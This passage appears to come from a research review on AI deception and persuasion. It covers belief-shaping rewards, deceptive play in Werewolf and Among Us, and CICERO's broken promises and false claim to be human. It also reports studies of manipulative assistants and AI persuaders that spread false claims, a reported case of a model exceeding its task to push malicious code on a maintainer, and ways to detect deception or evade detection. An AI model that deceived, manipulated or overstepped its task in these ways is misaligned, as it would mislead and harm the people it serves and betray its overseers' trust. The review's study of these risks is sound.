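The skill therefore works on more than one model. But all the listeners followed the same written procedure for deciding when to accept, and people don't follow such a procedure.

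These persuaders meet few of the conditions that Sane and colleagues rely on. They have no list of secret roles and no record of how a player in each role would behave. The listener updates its own beliefs, and the software queries it for the result. PROBE-RPO needs access to the listener's probabilities during training, but the trained persuader worked without them.

### Listeners who depart from Bayes' rule

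A simulated listener is useful for training only if its beliefs change roughly as people's do. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had language models follow several rules for imperfect belief updating from psychology and economics.

One of these, Grether's model, raises the two ingredients of Bayes' rule to separate powers:

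new belief ∝ (probability of the evidence)^β × (old belief)^α

With both powers at 1, this is Bayes' rule. Setting β to 0.5 weakens the evidence, just as a D-BOS temperature of 2 does. If α is 0.5 instead, the observer gives too little weight to how rare red players are. In the running example from Rescue the General, seeing a player approach the general then raises the observer's belief that the player is red from 0.2 to 0.75, rather than to 0.6.

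A second rule moves the listener only part of the way from its old belief to the Bayesian one (halfway would be 0.4 in this example). Under a third rule, "motivated updating", the listener decides how far to move by weighing accuracy against the comfort of keeping its old belief.

Cheng and colleagues applied these rules to criminal trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One model played the prosecution, which gains from a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and another played the court. Small models followed the rules poorly at first. Training them on the correct answers reduced the error in their beliefs by 26.5%, even for settings outside the range used in training.

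Prosecutors trained against a mixture of these courts changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than those trained only against Bayesian courts. Some of this advantage remained when GPT-5-mini played the court. Example transcripts suggest that the prosecutors learned to stress causal links, anticipate objections and take more care with weak evidence.

The gain is modest, but the method can fit its model of the listener to real people. Cheng and colleagues estimated α and β for the judges in 446 court sessions from their actual verdicts. With the stronger language models, simulations that used these estimates matched the verdicts better than simulations based on a written description of the judge. Anyone with enough records of an audience's decisions could estimate the same values for that audience before training a persuader.

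### Agreement is not deception

The persuaders in the studies by Han and colleagues, Cheng and You, and Liu and colleagues all earned rewards for agreement, as did the Old Bailey prosecutors. They received no extra reward or penalty for making a listener believe something false.

The size of a change in belief doesn't show whether the listener was honestly persuaded or deceived. Suppose a buyer puts the probability that a house has a garage at 0.5, and the house has none. An honest answer might lower the buyer's belief to 0.1, and a lie might raise it to 0.9. Both change the belief by 0.4. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes instead measuring the distance between the listener's belief and the truth, which is 0.1 after the honest answer and 0.9 after the lie. Of the measures tested in the paper,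 this one matched human judgements of deception most closely.

They also trained models with a penalty for leaving listeners with false beliefs, and these models were 77.6% less deceptive than other models trained to follow instructions. Calculating the penalty requires somebody to know the truth, which is easy for the features of an invented house but not for most of the debate topics in ToMAP. A developer who reversed the sign of the penalty would reward models for deceiving listeners in conversation.

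Rewarding language models for winning approval can lead them to make more false claims, even when nobody asks them to. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A simulated audience chose between pairs of messages, and El and Zou trained the models on the winners, using two training methods. The rate of false or misleading claims rose after training in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, type of message and training method.

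Most of the increases were small. One model misdescribed products in 0.9% of its sales pitches before training and in 1.3% or 1.4% afterwards, depending on the training method. Its rate of disinformation in social media posts rose more, from 1.7% to 4.0% or 4.8%. But the other model's disinformation rate fell, from 7.8% to 6.6% or 5.5%.

It is also unclear whether the models made false claims because those claims worked. After training, the first model's sales pitches contained more false claims but won at most half a percentage point more often. Under Ward's definition, a false claim counts as deception only if causing a false belief was part of the reason for making it, and these results don't establish that.

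### Paying for false beliefs in conversation

Researchers have rewarded language models directly for creating false beliefs, but only in hidden-role games. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a version of Among Us in which one imposter secretly kills crewmates. When somebody finds a body, the players discuss it in ordinary sentences and vote to eject a suspect.

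After each message, the software added up the probabilities that the surviving crewmates gave to the true imposter. A crewmate's reward was the increase in this total since the previous message, and the imposter's was the decrease. This reward is close to BBM's bonus, but with sentences instead of moves on a grid. It is programmed deception in the terms of *AI Deception*.

The imposters learned to talk like crewmates and to accuse someone else when suspected. Crewmates who hadn't seen the murder sometimes believed them. But the crewmates were learning too, and they still won 51% to 56% of games against imposters trained to beat them.

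The crewmates also lied. They were rewarded for making the others' beliefs about the imposter more accurate, yet they sometimes invented evidence to get the right player ejected. The reward covered only beliefs about who the imposter was, so they were free to mislead the others about what they had seen. Sarkar and colleagues think this could be dangerous outside the game and suggest training for truthfulness as a next step.

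*Multi-agent KTO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to play Werewolf, in which the werewolves kill a villager each night and all the players debate and vote someone out by day. The model learned from recorded games rather than during play. Individual moves and speeches in those games were labelled "desirable" or "unacceptable", and one sign of an unacceptable speech was that the other players voted the speaker out. This labelling indirectly rewards a werewolf for speeches that leave the villagers with false beliefs.

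The model won 61% of its games on average against a range of other models, compared with 55% for a version that had only imitated expert players. Against experienced human players, it won 12 of 20 games, including 7 of the 10 it played as the werewolves.

When Ye and colleagues replaced one Werewolf role with a new one, the trained model still won 56% of its games, while a rival system with a separate network for decisions no longer worked. However, GPT-4o, which had no special training for Werewolf, also won 56%, so the trained model had lost most of its advantage over it.

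Rewards for false beliefs can therefore work in free text, and rewards for agreement can work without a fixed set of roles. None of these systems rewards false beliefs in conversation outside a game, but nothing in their methods rules it out. PROBE-RPO could do it if its three questions were about a false statement that the developer wanted people to believe.

### Does deception learned in a game spread?

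A model that has learned to lie in the game Werewolf might become less honest when it answers ordinary questions. Or it might learn to treat lying as just part of the game, as most people do. No published experiment appears to have trained a model to deceive in a game and then measured its honesty outside it.

Ye and colleagues call bluffing in games "fundamentally different from real-world deception", but they did not test their model's honesty outside the game. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) argues that deception methods follow a predictable path from games to real applications. It relies on a review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms, seven of which gave no formal definition of deception. Its argument is about people reusing published methods, which could happen even if every model trained on a game stayed honest outside it.

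Deceptive strategies can also spread as text. In *Triadic Werewolf* (2026), language models kept written notes on what they had learned from their own games, and DeepSeek-V3.1's notes included elaborate deceptive strategies. The paper warns that someone could use the same process to produce deceptive instructions for use outside a game, which would require no change to the model.

The nearest experimental evidence comes from training on other kinds of bad behaviour. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o to write insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of unrelated questions, up from none. Hu and colleagues found that making just 1% of the training examples misaligned reduced honest behaviour by more than 20%. These results make it plausible that deception learned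 in games could spread too. But a model might learn a different lesson from games, because insecure code harms the person who receives it, while a werewolf's lies are within the rules.

Skills carry over between games. *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* (Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model on other conversation games sometimes improved its play at a game more than training on that game did. The study measured success at the games, not honesty.

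*Four Bridges* (2026) measures how often models deceive in a game without being told to. Every model it tested deceived at least some of the time, with rates ranging from 6% to 100% and averaging 73%. The paper suggests that models acquire this tendency in training and will show it wherever the incentives are similar, but presents this as an expectation rather than a finding.

A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could train one copy of a model to play only werewolves and another to play only villagers, then compare both with the original on questions unrelated to games. The villager copy matters because Sarkar's crewmates learned to invent evidence while playing for the honest side. If both copies became less honest, the cause could be the pressure to win arguments rather than the deceptive role.

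## Can such systems deceive people?

AI players have misled people in games, and in large experiments AI systems have changed what people believe and do outside games. But no published study appears to have taken an agent that learned to shape beliefs in a game and tested it on people in other settings. This gap is easy to miss because a program that beats people at a game that involves lying seems able to deceive people in general.

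### CICERO's promises

Diplomacy is a board game about war in Europe. Its seven players negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and they are free to break their promises. In 2022, Meta presented CICERO, which combines a language model that writes messages with a planner that chooses moves. Meta's paper, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, reports that over 40 games in an anonymous online league, CICERO scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

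Meta meant CICERO to be honest and trained it to send messages that matched the moves it expected to make. Each such message reflects CICERO's plan at the time it is sent, but the planner can still choose a different move later, breaking CICERO's promise to the other player.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues examined CICERO's games for their 2023 survey, *AI Deception* (not the later survey of that name by Chen and colleagues). In one game CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then told England that it would help defend the North Sea, and told Germany once England believed this. The promise to England was deceptive in Ward's sense if Park and colleagues are right that CICERO never meant to keep it, but not if CICERO meant to keep it when it made it. They infer CICERO's intention from the messages. A record of what the planner intended when CICERO wrote to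 England would be better evidence. Because they picked out striking cases, the survey shows that CICERO misled people but not how often.

In another of their examples, CICERO's servers went down for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. CICERO had learned to write from human players' messages, so it was probably imitating the kind of excuse people give. Diplomacy players accept that opponents may make false promises about moves, but that hardly covers false statements about whether an opponent is human.

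Meta told AFP in 2024 that CICERO was purely a research project, trained only to play Diplomacy, and that the company had no plans to use the work in its products. This statement addresses concerns about what Meta might do next, but not whether training CICERO to send honest messages had worked.

It is also unclear how much CICERO's messages helped it win. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) describes 24 more games, with two to four people in each and CICERO in the other seats. The researchers recorded the moves people planned before negotiating, to see whether the 27,665 messages between people and CICERO changed those plans. CICERO ended with more territory than the people on average, but the researchers concluded that it won through strategy and was weak at deception and persuasion. The players knew that a program was taking part and could usually identify it. On a scale where 1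 means finding every program without mistaking a person for one, people facing CICERO for the first time scored 0.77, and returning players scored higher.

### Who judged the Mafia games?

Kao, Vats and Davis concluded in *Hidden in Plain Text* (January 2026) that language models deceive better than people in Mafia, which is much the same game as Werewolf. They had copies of GPT-4o play 35 games among themselves, each with two mafia players and eight bystanders. They compared these with 28 games between people hired online, taken from an older dataset.

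GPT-4-Turbo, not a person, judged both sets. It read the transcripts with the roles removed and named the two players it thought were mafia. "Better than humans" therefore means that GPT-4-Turbo made more mistakes about games among copies of another language model than about games among people.

| | Games among models | Games among people |
|---|---|---|
| Judge named at least one mafia player | 52.3% | 58.6% |
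| Random guessing would name at least one | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Judge named both mafia players | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| Random guessing would name both | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Average messages per game | 269 | 73 |
| Average words per message | 110 | 6 |

The human games had fewer players on average, which makes guessing a little easier. Allowing for that, the gap in naming at least one mafia player shrinks from about 6 points to about 4. The judge read each game once per day of play, up to the end of that day, so the percentages come from 111 readings of the model games and 87 of the human games. Even if every reading were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points. Kao and colleagues call the result consistent across days, but it had reversed by the fourth day, when the judge named at least one mafia player in 7 of 9 model games and 5 of 8 human games.

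The model games also contain nearly 70 times as many words as the human games. A mafia player that writes like GPT-4o blends in easily when all the bystanders are GPT-4o too, but the same long, fluent messages might give it away at once among human players.

The clearest case of AI deceiving people in games is still the Werewolf model of Ye and colleagues, which won 7 of its 10 games as the werewolves against experienced players, though ten games is very few. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) reports a laboratory study in which 44 people played Avalon with AI agents, but the agents played only on the good side.

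The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has worked on a far larger scale. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the institute's research, Gausen (2025) described deception games with 16,000 people, who had a reason to keep a secret if their partner was an AI. Gausen called AI systems "superhuman" at extracting these secrets but gave no success rates. An AI that gets the secret has probably made the person falsely believe it is human. But people also let secrets slip to partners they distrust, so the result measures more than lying.

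*RogueAI* (2026) points out that most other studies of this kind have models play only against other models. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), in which language models played Among Us, lists games that mix people and AI as future work.

### Advice with a hidden aim

Outside games, people don't expect the other side to have a secret role. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about purchases or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as an excessive purchase or blaming oneself. People rated the options, talked to an AI assistant and then rated the options again.

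Some people got an assistant that tried to help them. Others got one that secretly aimed to steer them towards a harmful option, and a third group got one with the same hidden aim and a set of established psychological tactics.

| Decision and assistant | Switched to a harmful option | Switched to the good option | Found the assistant helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases, helpful | 28.3% | 31.7% | 97.5% |
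| Purchases, hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 86.8% |
| Purchases, hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 78.9% |
| Emotional, helpful | 12.8% | 28.2% | 87.1% |
| Emotional, hidden aim | 42.3% | 11.7% | 86.4% |
| Emotional, hidden aim and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% | 75.6% |

The paper's figures for purchases are 35.8% and 62.3% in the abstract but 28.3% and 61.4% in the results. The effect is large in both versions. The list of tactics did not increase the effect, so a developer who wanted to manipulate customers would not need to know any psychology.

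The third assistant used fabricated information in only 3.9% of its replies about purchases and 1.9% of its replies about emotional problems. Its most common tactic was to make people feel good. Most people wrongly believed the assistant was helping them, and that belief led to the harm. In the purchase scenarios, 13.2% of people with the second assistant and 28.9% with the third mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked.

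Nobody in this experiment could lose money, and people may be more careful when they can. The assistants were also following instructions, so the results show what a manipulative assistant can do to people but not whether training would produce one.

### Training a persuader on people

The AI Security Institute's review *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (December 2026) draws on dozens of the institute's own studies with more than 80,000 participants. It reports that AI can do better than human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations. The underlying studies are more informative than this headline finding because some also checked whether the persuaders told the truth.

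In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK discuss political questions with 19 language models. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers also used language models, checked against professional fact-checkers, to assess 466,769 claims made by the 19 models.

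One part of this work comes close to belief shaping. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations between people and GPT-4o to predict how much a given reply would change the person's mind. The persuader then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The predictor does a similar job to the critic in D-BOS, except that its target is the change of belief itself. It also learned from real people, whereas Han and colleagues and Liu and colleagues trained their persuaders on simulated listeners.

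The table compares this method with three other changes. All figures are in percentage points.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor chooses each reply (Llama models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training on the most persuasive past conversations (Llama models) | +0.26 (could be chance) | +4.89 |
| Instruction to use made-up information (largest Llama model) | −0.73 (could be chance) | −2.51 |
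| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |

The predictor raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older GPT-4o, a much larger system. It raised the effect of the most advanced models by only 0.63 points on average. Someone with modest resources could therefore build a strong persuader, but would gain little by applying this method to a model that was already persuasive.

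Persuasion often rose as accuracy fell, but the false claims were not necessarily what persuaded people. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The number of factual claims, true or false, predicted persuasion, and models that made more claims also got more of them wrong. In the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training, the persuader made 22 checkable claims per conversation and nearly 30% were inaccurate, compared with about 6 claims and 16% on average. The errors look like a by-product of the pressure to say more. If so, they would not be deception in Ward's sense, although they misinformed the people who believed them just as much as deception would have.

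### Against champions and canvassers

A year later, the institute tested AI against human experts in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's views by 8.3 points, and AI moved people's views by 4.6 points more than that. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

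The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to a human pace and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it for a further eight hours, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

People were very bad at noticing when these claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims made people feel they had learned just as much as accurate ones did, and the two were about equally associated with persuasion. Listeners like these would put up little resistance to an AI that did try to deceive them.

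Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to deception in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. The models could both raise and lower belief in the theories, and arguing against them was not consistently more effective than arguing for them. People also rated the model as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy.

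Models promoting conspiracy theories were much less persuasive when instructed to give only accurate information. Made-up information did not help political persuaders, however, and the reason may be the difference in subject. On most political questions, a persuader can find plenty of true facts for either side and gains little by inventing more. A conspiracy theory has few true facts in its favour, so a rule against false claims removes most of what a persuader could say. If this is right, honesty rules protect people best where the lie is about a plain matter of fact. Costello and colleagues also found that later corrections reversed the effect, and that one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

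### From opinions to actions

A deceiver usually wants people to do something, and a change in their beliefs is a poor guide to whether they will do it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which AI raised the share who signed real petitions by up to 19.7 percentage points. But AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour were not correlated, and giving people more information, which was very effective at changing opinions, made no detectable difference to what they did. A system trained to maximise belief change, like Liu's persuader with only the belief reward, could therefore change people's beliefs without getting them to act.

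In the 2026 contest, Hackenburg and colleagues also let people donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence. This time the researchers told the AI to explain what each donation would achieve.

The effects on opinion had mostly faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. Fading matters less when deception needs to work only once, since someone deceived into buying the wrong product has lost the money even if they later change their mind.

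People disagree about whether any of this happens outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that a technology this powerful, available to every campaign and intelligence agency, should have produced visible results by now, and finds none. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks this advantage probably doesn't extend outside the lab. The AI Security Institute has found little evidence of large-scale malicious persuasion by AI.

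One likely reason is that few voters would give a campaign's chatbot 14 minutes, the median length of conversations in the 2026 contest, whose participants were paid. An assistant that people already consult doesn't have this problem, because they start the conversation themselves and want its advice. Successful deception is also harder to detect than an advertising campaign, so the lack of recorded cases is weaker evidence than the lack of a swing in the polls.

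At least one model has reportedly tried to deceive a person. According to the AI Security Institute, the model went beyond its permitted task during a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026 and tried to talk the human maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code.

### Does game training carry over to people?

CICERO interacted with people only in games of Diplomacy. The political persuaders interacted with people outside games but had not been trained in one. Sane and colleagues, and Aitchison and colleagues, tested their agents only against other programs. Sabour and colleagues doubt that we can learn much about real life from results in games, because a game reduces behaviour to predictable patterns such as bluffing for points and may leave out the biases and emotions that affect real decisions. Their argument is a reason to expect weak transfer, but it isn't based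 on a measurement of transfer.

Agents trained with BBM or D-BOS can only move, shoot, vote or choose a team, so they can't act outside their games. But people could play the other roles. A person playing blue in Rescue the General could meet red players trained with and without the bonus for looking innocent, and state after each encounter how likely the other player is to be red. This would show whether the drop in accuracy that Aitchison and colleagues measured in trained blue agents also occurs in people. The drop could be larger or smaller in people, who would not have trained alongside red.

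Testing transfer beyond the game requires a language model. The comparison suggested earlier, between werewolf and villager copies, would work here too, with several copies of each.

After training, the copies would advise people on something unrelated to the game, such as which of two products to buy, and would earn a commission on one of them. The researchers must know which product is better, and the better one should carry the commission half of the time, so that they can distinguish an adviser that deceives from one that is simply persuasive. People would state their beliefs as probabilities before and after the conversation and then spend a small amount of real money.

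The instructions also determine what the researchers can test. Telling the copies to mislead people tests whether the game improved the models' skill at deception, while mentioning only the commission tests whether it made them more inclined to deceive. A model could become more skilled at deception while remaining honest by default, and someone who wanted a dishonest model could still use that skill.

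Such a study would have to be large. Suppose the villager copies led 30% of people to the worse product and the werewolf copies led 35%. The researchers would need about 1,400 people for each group of copies to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Sabour and colleagues had about 39 people for each assistant and type of decision, which was enough only because the effect was large. The researchers would also need to explain the deception fully to participants afterwards, because getting their consent to its details beforehand would spoil the test.

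### When the target is an adversary

Such systems could also target people other than customers and voters. Lyndon Benke, one of BBM's three authors, worked at the Defence Science and Technology Group, part of Australia's Department of Defence. The department and the country's Office of National Intelligence funded the research through a programme called AI for Decision Making.

This shows that defence and intelligence bodies thought the subject worth funding, but not whether they wanted to use deception or to defend against it. A defence department has reason to want either. Aitchison and colleagues list cyber-attacks and warfare among the settings where deception is common, and observe that there has been little research on using deceptive strategies or defending against them.

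The funding also does not show that anybody has used BBM. The paper describes a grid game and eight training runs, and anyone can download its published code. It mentions no contract for a working system and no trial against human operators, either of which would be evidence of use.

Deceiving an enemy raises different moral questions from deceiving a customer. The laws of war permit ruses such as decoys and camouflage, but not tricks such as pretending to surrender. An enemy is also harder to fool, because an enemy is already suspicious. In the running example, an observer who starts by putting the chance that a stranger is hostile at 0.2 lowers it to 0.06 after watching the stranger chop wood. A warier observer who starts at 0.5 lowers it only to 0.2.

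There is also a technical obstacle, because BBM learns from other agents' predictions about the deceiver, which no enemy will supply during training. A military developer would have to build a simulated enemy, and the deception would work only as far as the simulation was accurate. But the enemy's observer may itself be a program, such as one that sorts radar tracks or network traffic into threats and harmless activity. BBM has misled only other programs, but that is less of a limitation against such a target, and a person who trusts the program's output could be deceived without ever watching the agent.

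## How can a target tell that it is being deceived?

A target is least likely to notice deception when the deceiver can predict the target's reasoning but the target can't predict the deceiver's. Theories of strategic reasoning describe this with levels. A player at the bottom level reacts to events without modelling anyone, and a player at any higher level can only model opponents as reasoning at levels below its own. A target therefore can't consider the possibility that a deceiver is reasoning one level above it, however much evidence it sees. At the other extreme, nobody can mislead a fully informed observer on average.

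*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) gives such a target another way to protect itself, called the aleph (ℵ) mechanism. The target still cannot work out what the deceiver is doing, but it can notice that the deceiver isn't behaving like any agent it knows of, and respond so that the deceiver gains less from deceiving it.

### A sender who pretends to be random

Their main test is a 12-round ultimatum game. In each round, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as proposed, and if not, both get nothing.

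The receiver knows of three kinds of sender. One makes offers at random. The other two are selfish, with one insisting on keeping at least 0.1 for itself and the other at least 0.5. Refusing a low offer from a selfish sender is worthwhile because the sender will then offer more, but refusing a random sender achieves nothing, so the receiver should accept any offer it makes.

A selfish sender one level above the receiver can exploit this. It opens with a fairly high offer, which the simpler selfish senders would hardly ever make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them. In the simulations, the receiver held this false belief for all 12 rounds. Senders kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on how much they insisted on keeping.

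Bayes' rule fails here because a random sender is just as likely to offer 0.1 twelve times in a row as to make any other particular series of twelve offers. The rule only compares the explanations on the receiver's list with one another, so it doesn't test whether even the best of them fits the offers well.

### Checking whether any explanation fits

The aleph mechanism adds a check for deception. The receiver simulates 200 series of offers from each kind of sender it knows and compares the real game with them in two ways.

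In one check on the pattern of offers, the software compresses the real series and each simulated one with gzip, a common file-compression program. Repetitive series compress more than varied ones, so a long run of identical low offers stands out even though it is no less probable than any other series.

The receiver can also check its total reward. If it accepts every offer from a random sender, it should collect about 6 units over 12 rounds, and four times out of five the total will be between roughly 4.6 and 7.4. A sender who always offers 0.1 would give it only 1.2.

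After each round, the receiver updates its list:

still possible = possible before AND pattern is typical AND reward is typical

If a kind of sender fails either check, the receiver removes it from the list for the rest of the game. If the list becomes empty, the receiver concludes that it faces a sender outside its model and refuses every later offer, a policy economists call a grim trigger. The receiver loses all of its remaining income, but the sender loses too.

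The threat deters a deceiver that can foresee it. The sender can simulate the receiver, so it knows which offers would trigger refusals and offers more to avoid them. A deceiver that did not foresee the punishment would trigger it, and both players would lose.

The mechanism cut the ratio of the sender's total income to the receiver's by more than 40% with one pair of settings. But a lower ratio does not always mean that the receiver earns more. Against the sender that insisted on only 0.1, the best settings doubled the receiver's average income from 0.1 to 0.2 per round. The sender that insisted on half usually triggered the refusals early, leaving the receiver with less than 0.1. Only the loosest settings made the receiver better off against that sender.

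### Calling a bluff, and surviving it

The other test is a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Chance selects one of two payoff tables, which then applies for 12 rounds. The row player may know which table it is, but the column player does not, and neither sees any payoffs until the end. These are the row player's points:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
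| Table 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Under table 1, a simple row player chooses the top row, which has the higher average score across the three columns. The column player infers that table 1 applies and chooses the middle column, so both score 0. A row player one level higher opens with the bottom row, as if table 2 applied. The column player then chooses the left column, which would be safe under table 2 but loses it 4 points under table 1. The average gap between the two players' scores was 7 points, close to the maximum of 8 for a single round.

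A column player at a still higher level recognises the bluff and chooses the right column, so the row player loses 2 points each time. Because the row player cannot represent such an opponent, it attributes these losses to random mistakes and keeps bluffing.

Alon and colleagues gave the aleph mechanism to this row player, so it protected a bluffer from an opponent that had called its bluff. They did not give it to the column player that the bluffer had fooled. Because the payoffs were hidden, only the pattern check could work. Once that check failed, the row player switched to the row with the best worst case. In table 1 that is the top row, which an honest player would also choose. The column player responded with the middle column, and both scored 0.

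### What false alarms cost

The receiver in the ultimatum game has to decide how unusual a result must be before it counts as suspicious. If the reward check rejects the lowest and highest 10% of simulated totals, a random sender will fail it 20% of the time in any round. If it rejects 30% at each end, a random sender will fail 60% of the time. The receiver repeats the check every round and never reinstates a sender who has failed, so the cumulative chance of a false alarm grows as the game goes on.

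Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings. With the loosest settings, the receiver wrongly cut off a random sender in just under half of the games, and with the strictest, in nearly all of them. Even loose settings lowered the receiver's average income from random senders from 0.5 to about 0.4 per round.

With the mechanism, the receiver loses at least 0.1 per round against a genuine random sender and gains at most about 0.1 per round against a deceiver that insists on keeping 0.1. If those were the only two kinds of sender, the mechanism would benefit the receiver overall only if at least half of them were deceivers. A person dealing with an AI assistant is probably much less likely than that to be facing a deceiver, and would lose more by treating every oddity as betrayal. Alon and colleagues compare an oversensitive mechanism to paranoia.

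The reward check is also triggered when the receiver gets more than it expected, which is rarely a reason to end a beneficial relationship. The researchers suggest replacing the yes-or-no result with a degree of fit, so that the receiver could respond less drastically when its doubts are mild.

### A deceiver who knows the test

The deceiver in these simulations has full knowledge of the test. It varies its offers so that they don't compress too well, and gives away enough to keep the receiver's total within the limits. When meeting those limits is no longer profitable, it switches to the low offers it had been holding back and accepts the refusals that follow. Alon and colleagues describe this as an instance of Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less reliable once somebody has a reason to game it. The deceiver never reveals what it is, but hiding costs it money, some of which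 goes to the receiver.

This works because the sender gains a little in each round. Every low offer reduces the receiver's total, and a sender that imitated a random one perfectly would gain nothing. The method works less well against a deceiver that needs to succeed only once. In Rescue the General, a red player can chop wood like any lumberjack until it is close enough to shoot the general. The blue players' rewards look normal until that shot, and by then refusing to cooperate is pointless. The receiver has the same problem in the last round of the ultimatum game, after which it has nothing left to withhold.

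The mechanism also assumes that strange behaviour can only come from a player at an unfamiliar level. But a target's model of honest people may be wrong, and honest people are sometimes erratic. Alon and colleagues suggest applying similar checks to the output of language models, but they have tested the mechanism only in these two games. To use it in conversation, a target would need 200 believable simulations of what an honest adviser might say next.

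### Offers that are too good

In games with conversation, a target can check a proposal before acting on it. A Diplomacy player, for example, can estimate from the board what an offer is worth. Wongkamjan and colleagues (2025) worked on detectors that compare an offer with what the player would gain if it were sincere. Niculae and colleagues had earlier looked for signs of a coming betrayal in the players' conversations.

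CICERO, playing France, promised to help England defend the North Sea. The message alone gave England little reason for doubt, but England could have used the board to compare what France would gain by keeping the promise with what it would gain by moving into the North Sea itself. If France stood to gain much more by breaking the promise, England should have given little weight to the friendly tone.

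The target can make this comparison before losing anything, whereas the reward check in the aleph mechanism works only after a loss. The comparison requires a reliable way to value each outcome, which programs have for Diplomacy but not for most advice. It would also cast doubt on generous allies and miss deceivers who make only modest offers, such as a shopping assistant that steers somebody to the second-best kettle.

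### How wolves talk

The experiments on political persuasion showed that people are bad at noticing false claims in conversation, so a program that could recognise deception from wording alone would be useful. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, looked for signs of deception in the wording of 5,404 public statements from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf played by 12 language models. Their main comparison included only ordinary wolves and ordinary villagers, because special roles such as the seer, who can check one player's loyalty each night, have different things to talk about.

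Wolves used more words expressing certainty and more words expressing uncertainty, but both differences are tiny. For certainty, the difference is about one extra dictionary match in 1,350 words, and a single speech in these games is much shorter than that, with at most 240 Chinese characters.

The clearest difference in wording between wolves and villagers was in emotional emphasis, but almost all of it came from one word, *tai*, meaning "too". Without *tai*, the difference fell from 0.139 to 0.002 matches per 100 words. The word doesn't always express emotion: one wolf, for example, called two matching reports "too much of a coincidence", which is an argument about evidence. Even with *tai* included, choosing the more emphatic of a random wolf statement and a random villager statement would identify the wolf's only about 57% of the time.

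Human readers found more signs of deception. Three people who did not know the speakers' roles rated 392 statements on scales from 0 to 3. Wolves scored 0.42 higher than other players for defending themselves at excessive length and 0.32 higher for presenting themselves as fair and reliable. The two groups differed less in how much they talked about themselves and how emotional they sounded.

Cui and colleagues also asked five language models to guess a speaker's side from a single statement, after seeing two examples from each side. The models were right 60.8% to 70.2% of the time, against 50% for random guessing. That accuracy is useful in Werewolf, where several players are certain to be wolves, but much less useful when deception is rare. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time about both honest and deceptive speakers, and a user thinks there is a 1% chance that an assistant is manipulating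 them. If the judge calls one of the assistant's messages deceptive, that chance rises to only 2.3%.

It is also doubtful that these judges detect deception. Nobody checked which statements were false, and a player's role doesn't show this, since wolves can tell the truth and villagers can be mistaken. A simple text classifier distinguished the wolf side from ordinary villagers with 88.1% accuracy, but it distinguished the village's special roles from ordinary villagers with 89.8% accuracy, even though both are on the honest side. High accuracy may therefore mean only that a program has learned how each role talks.

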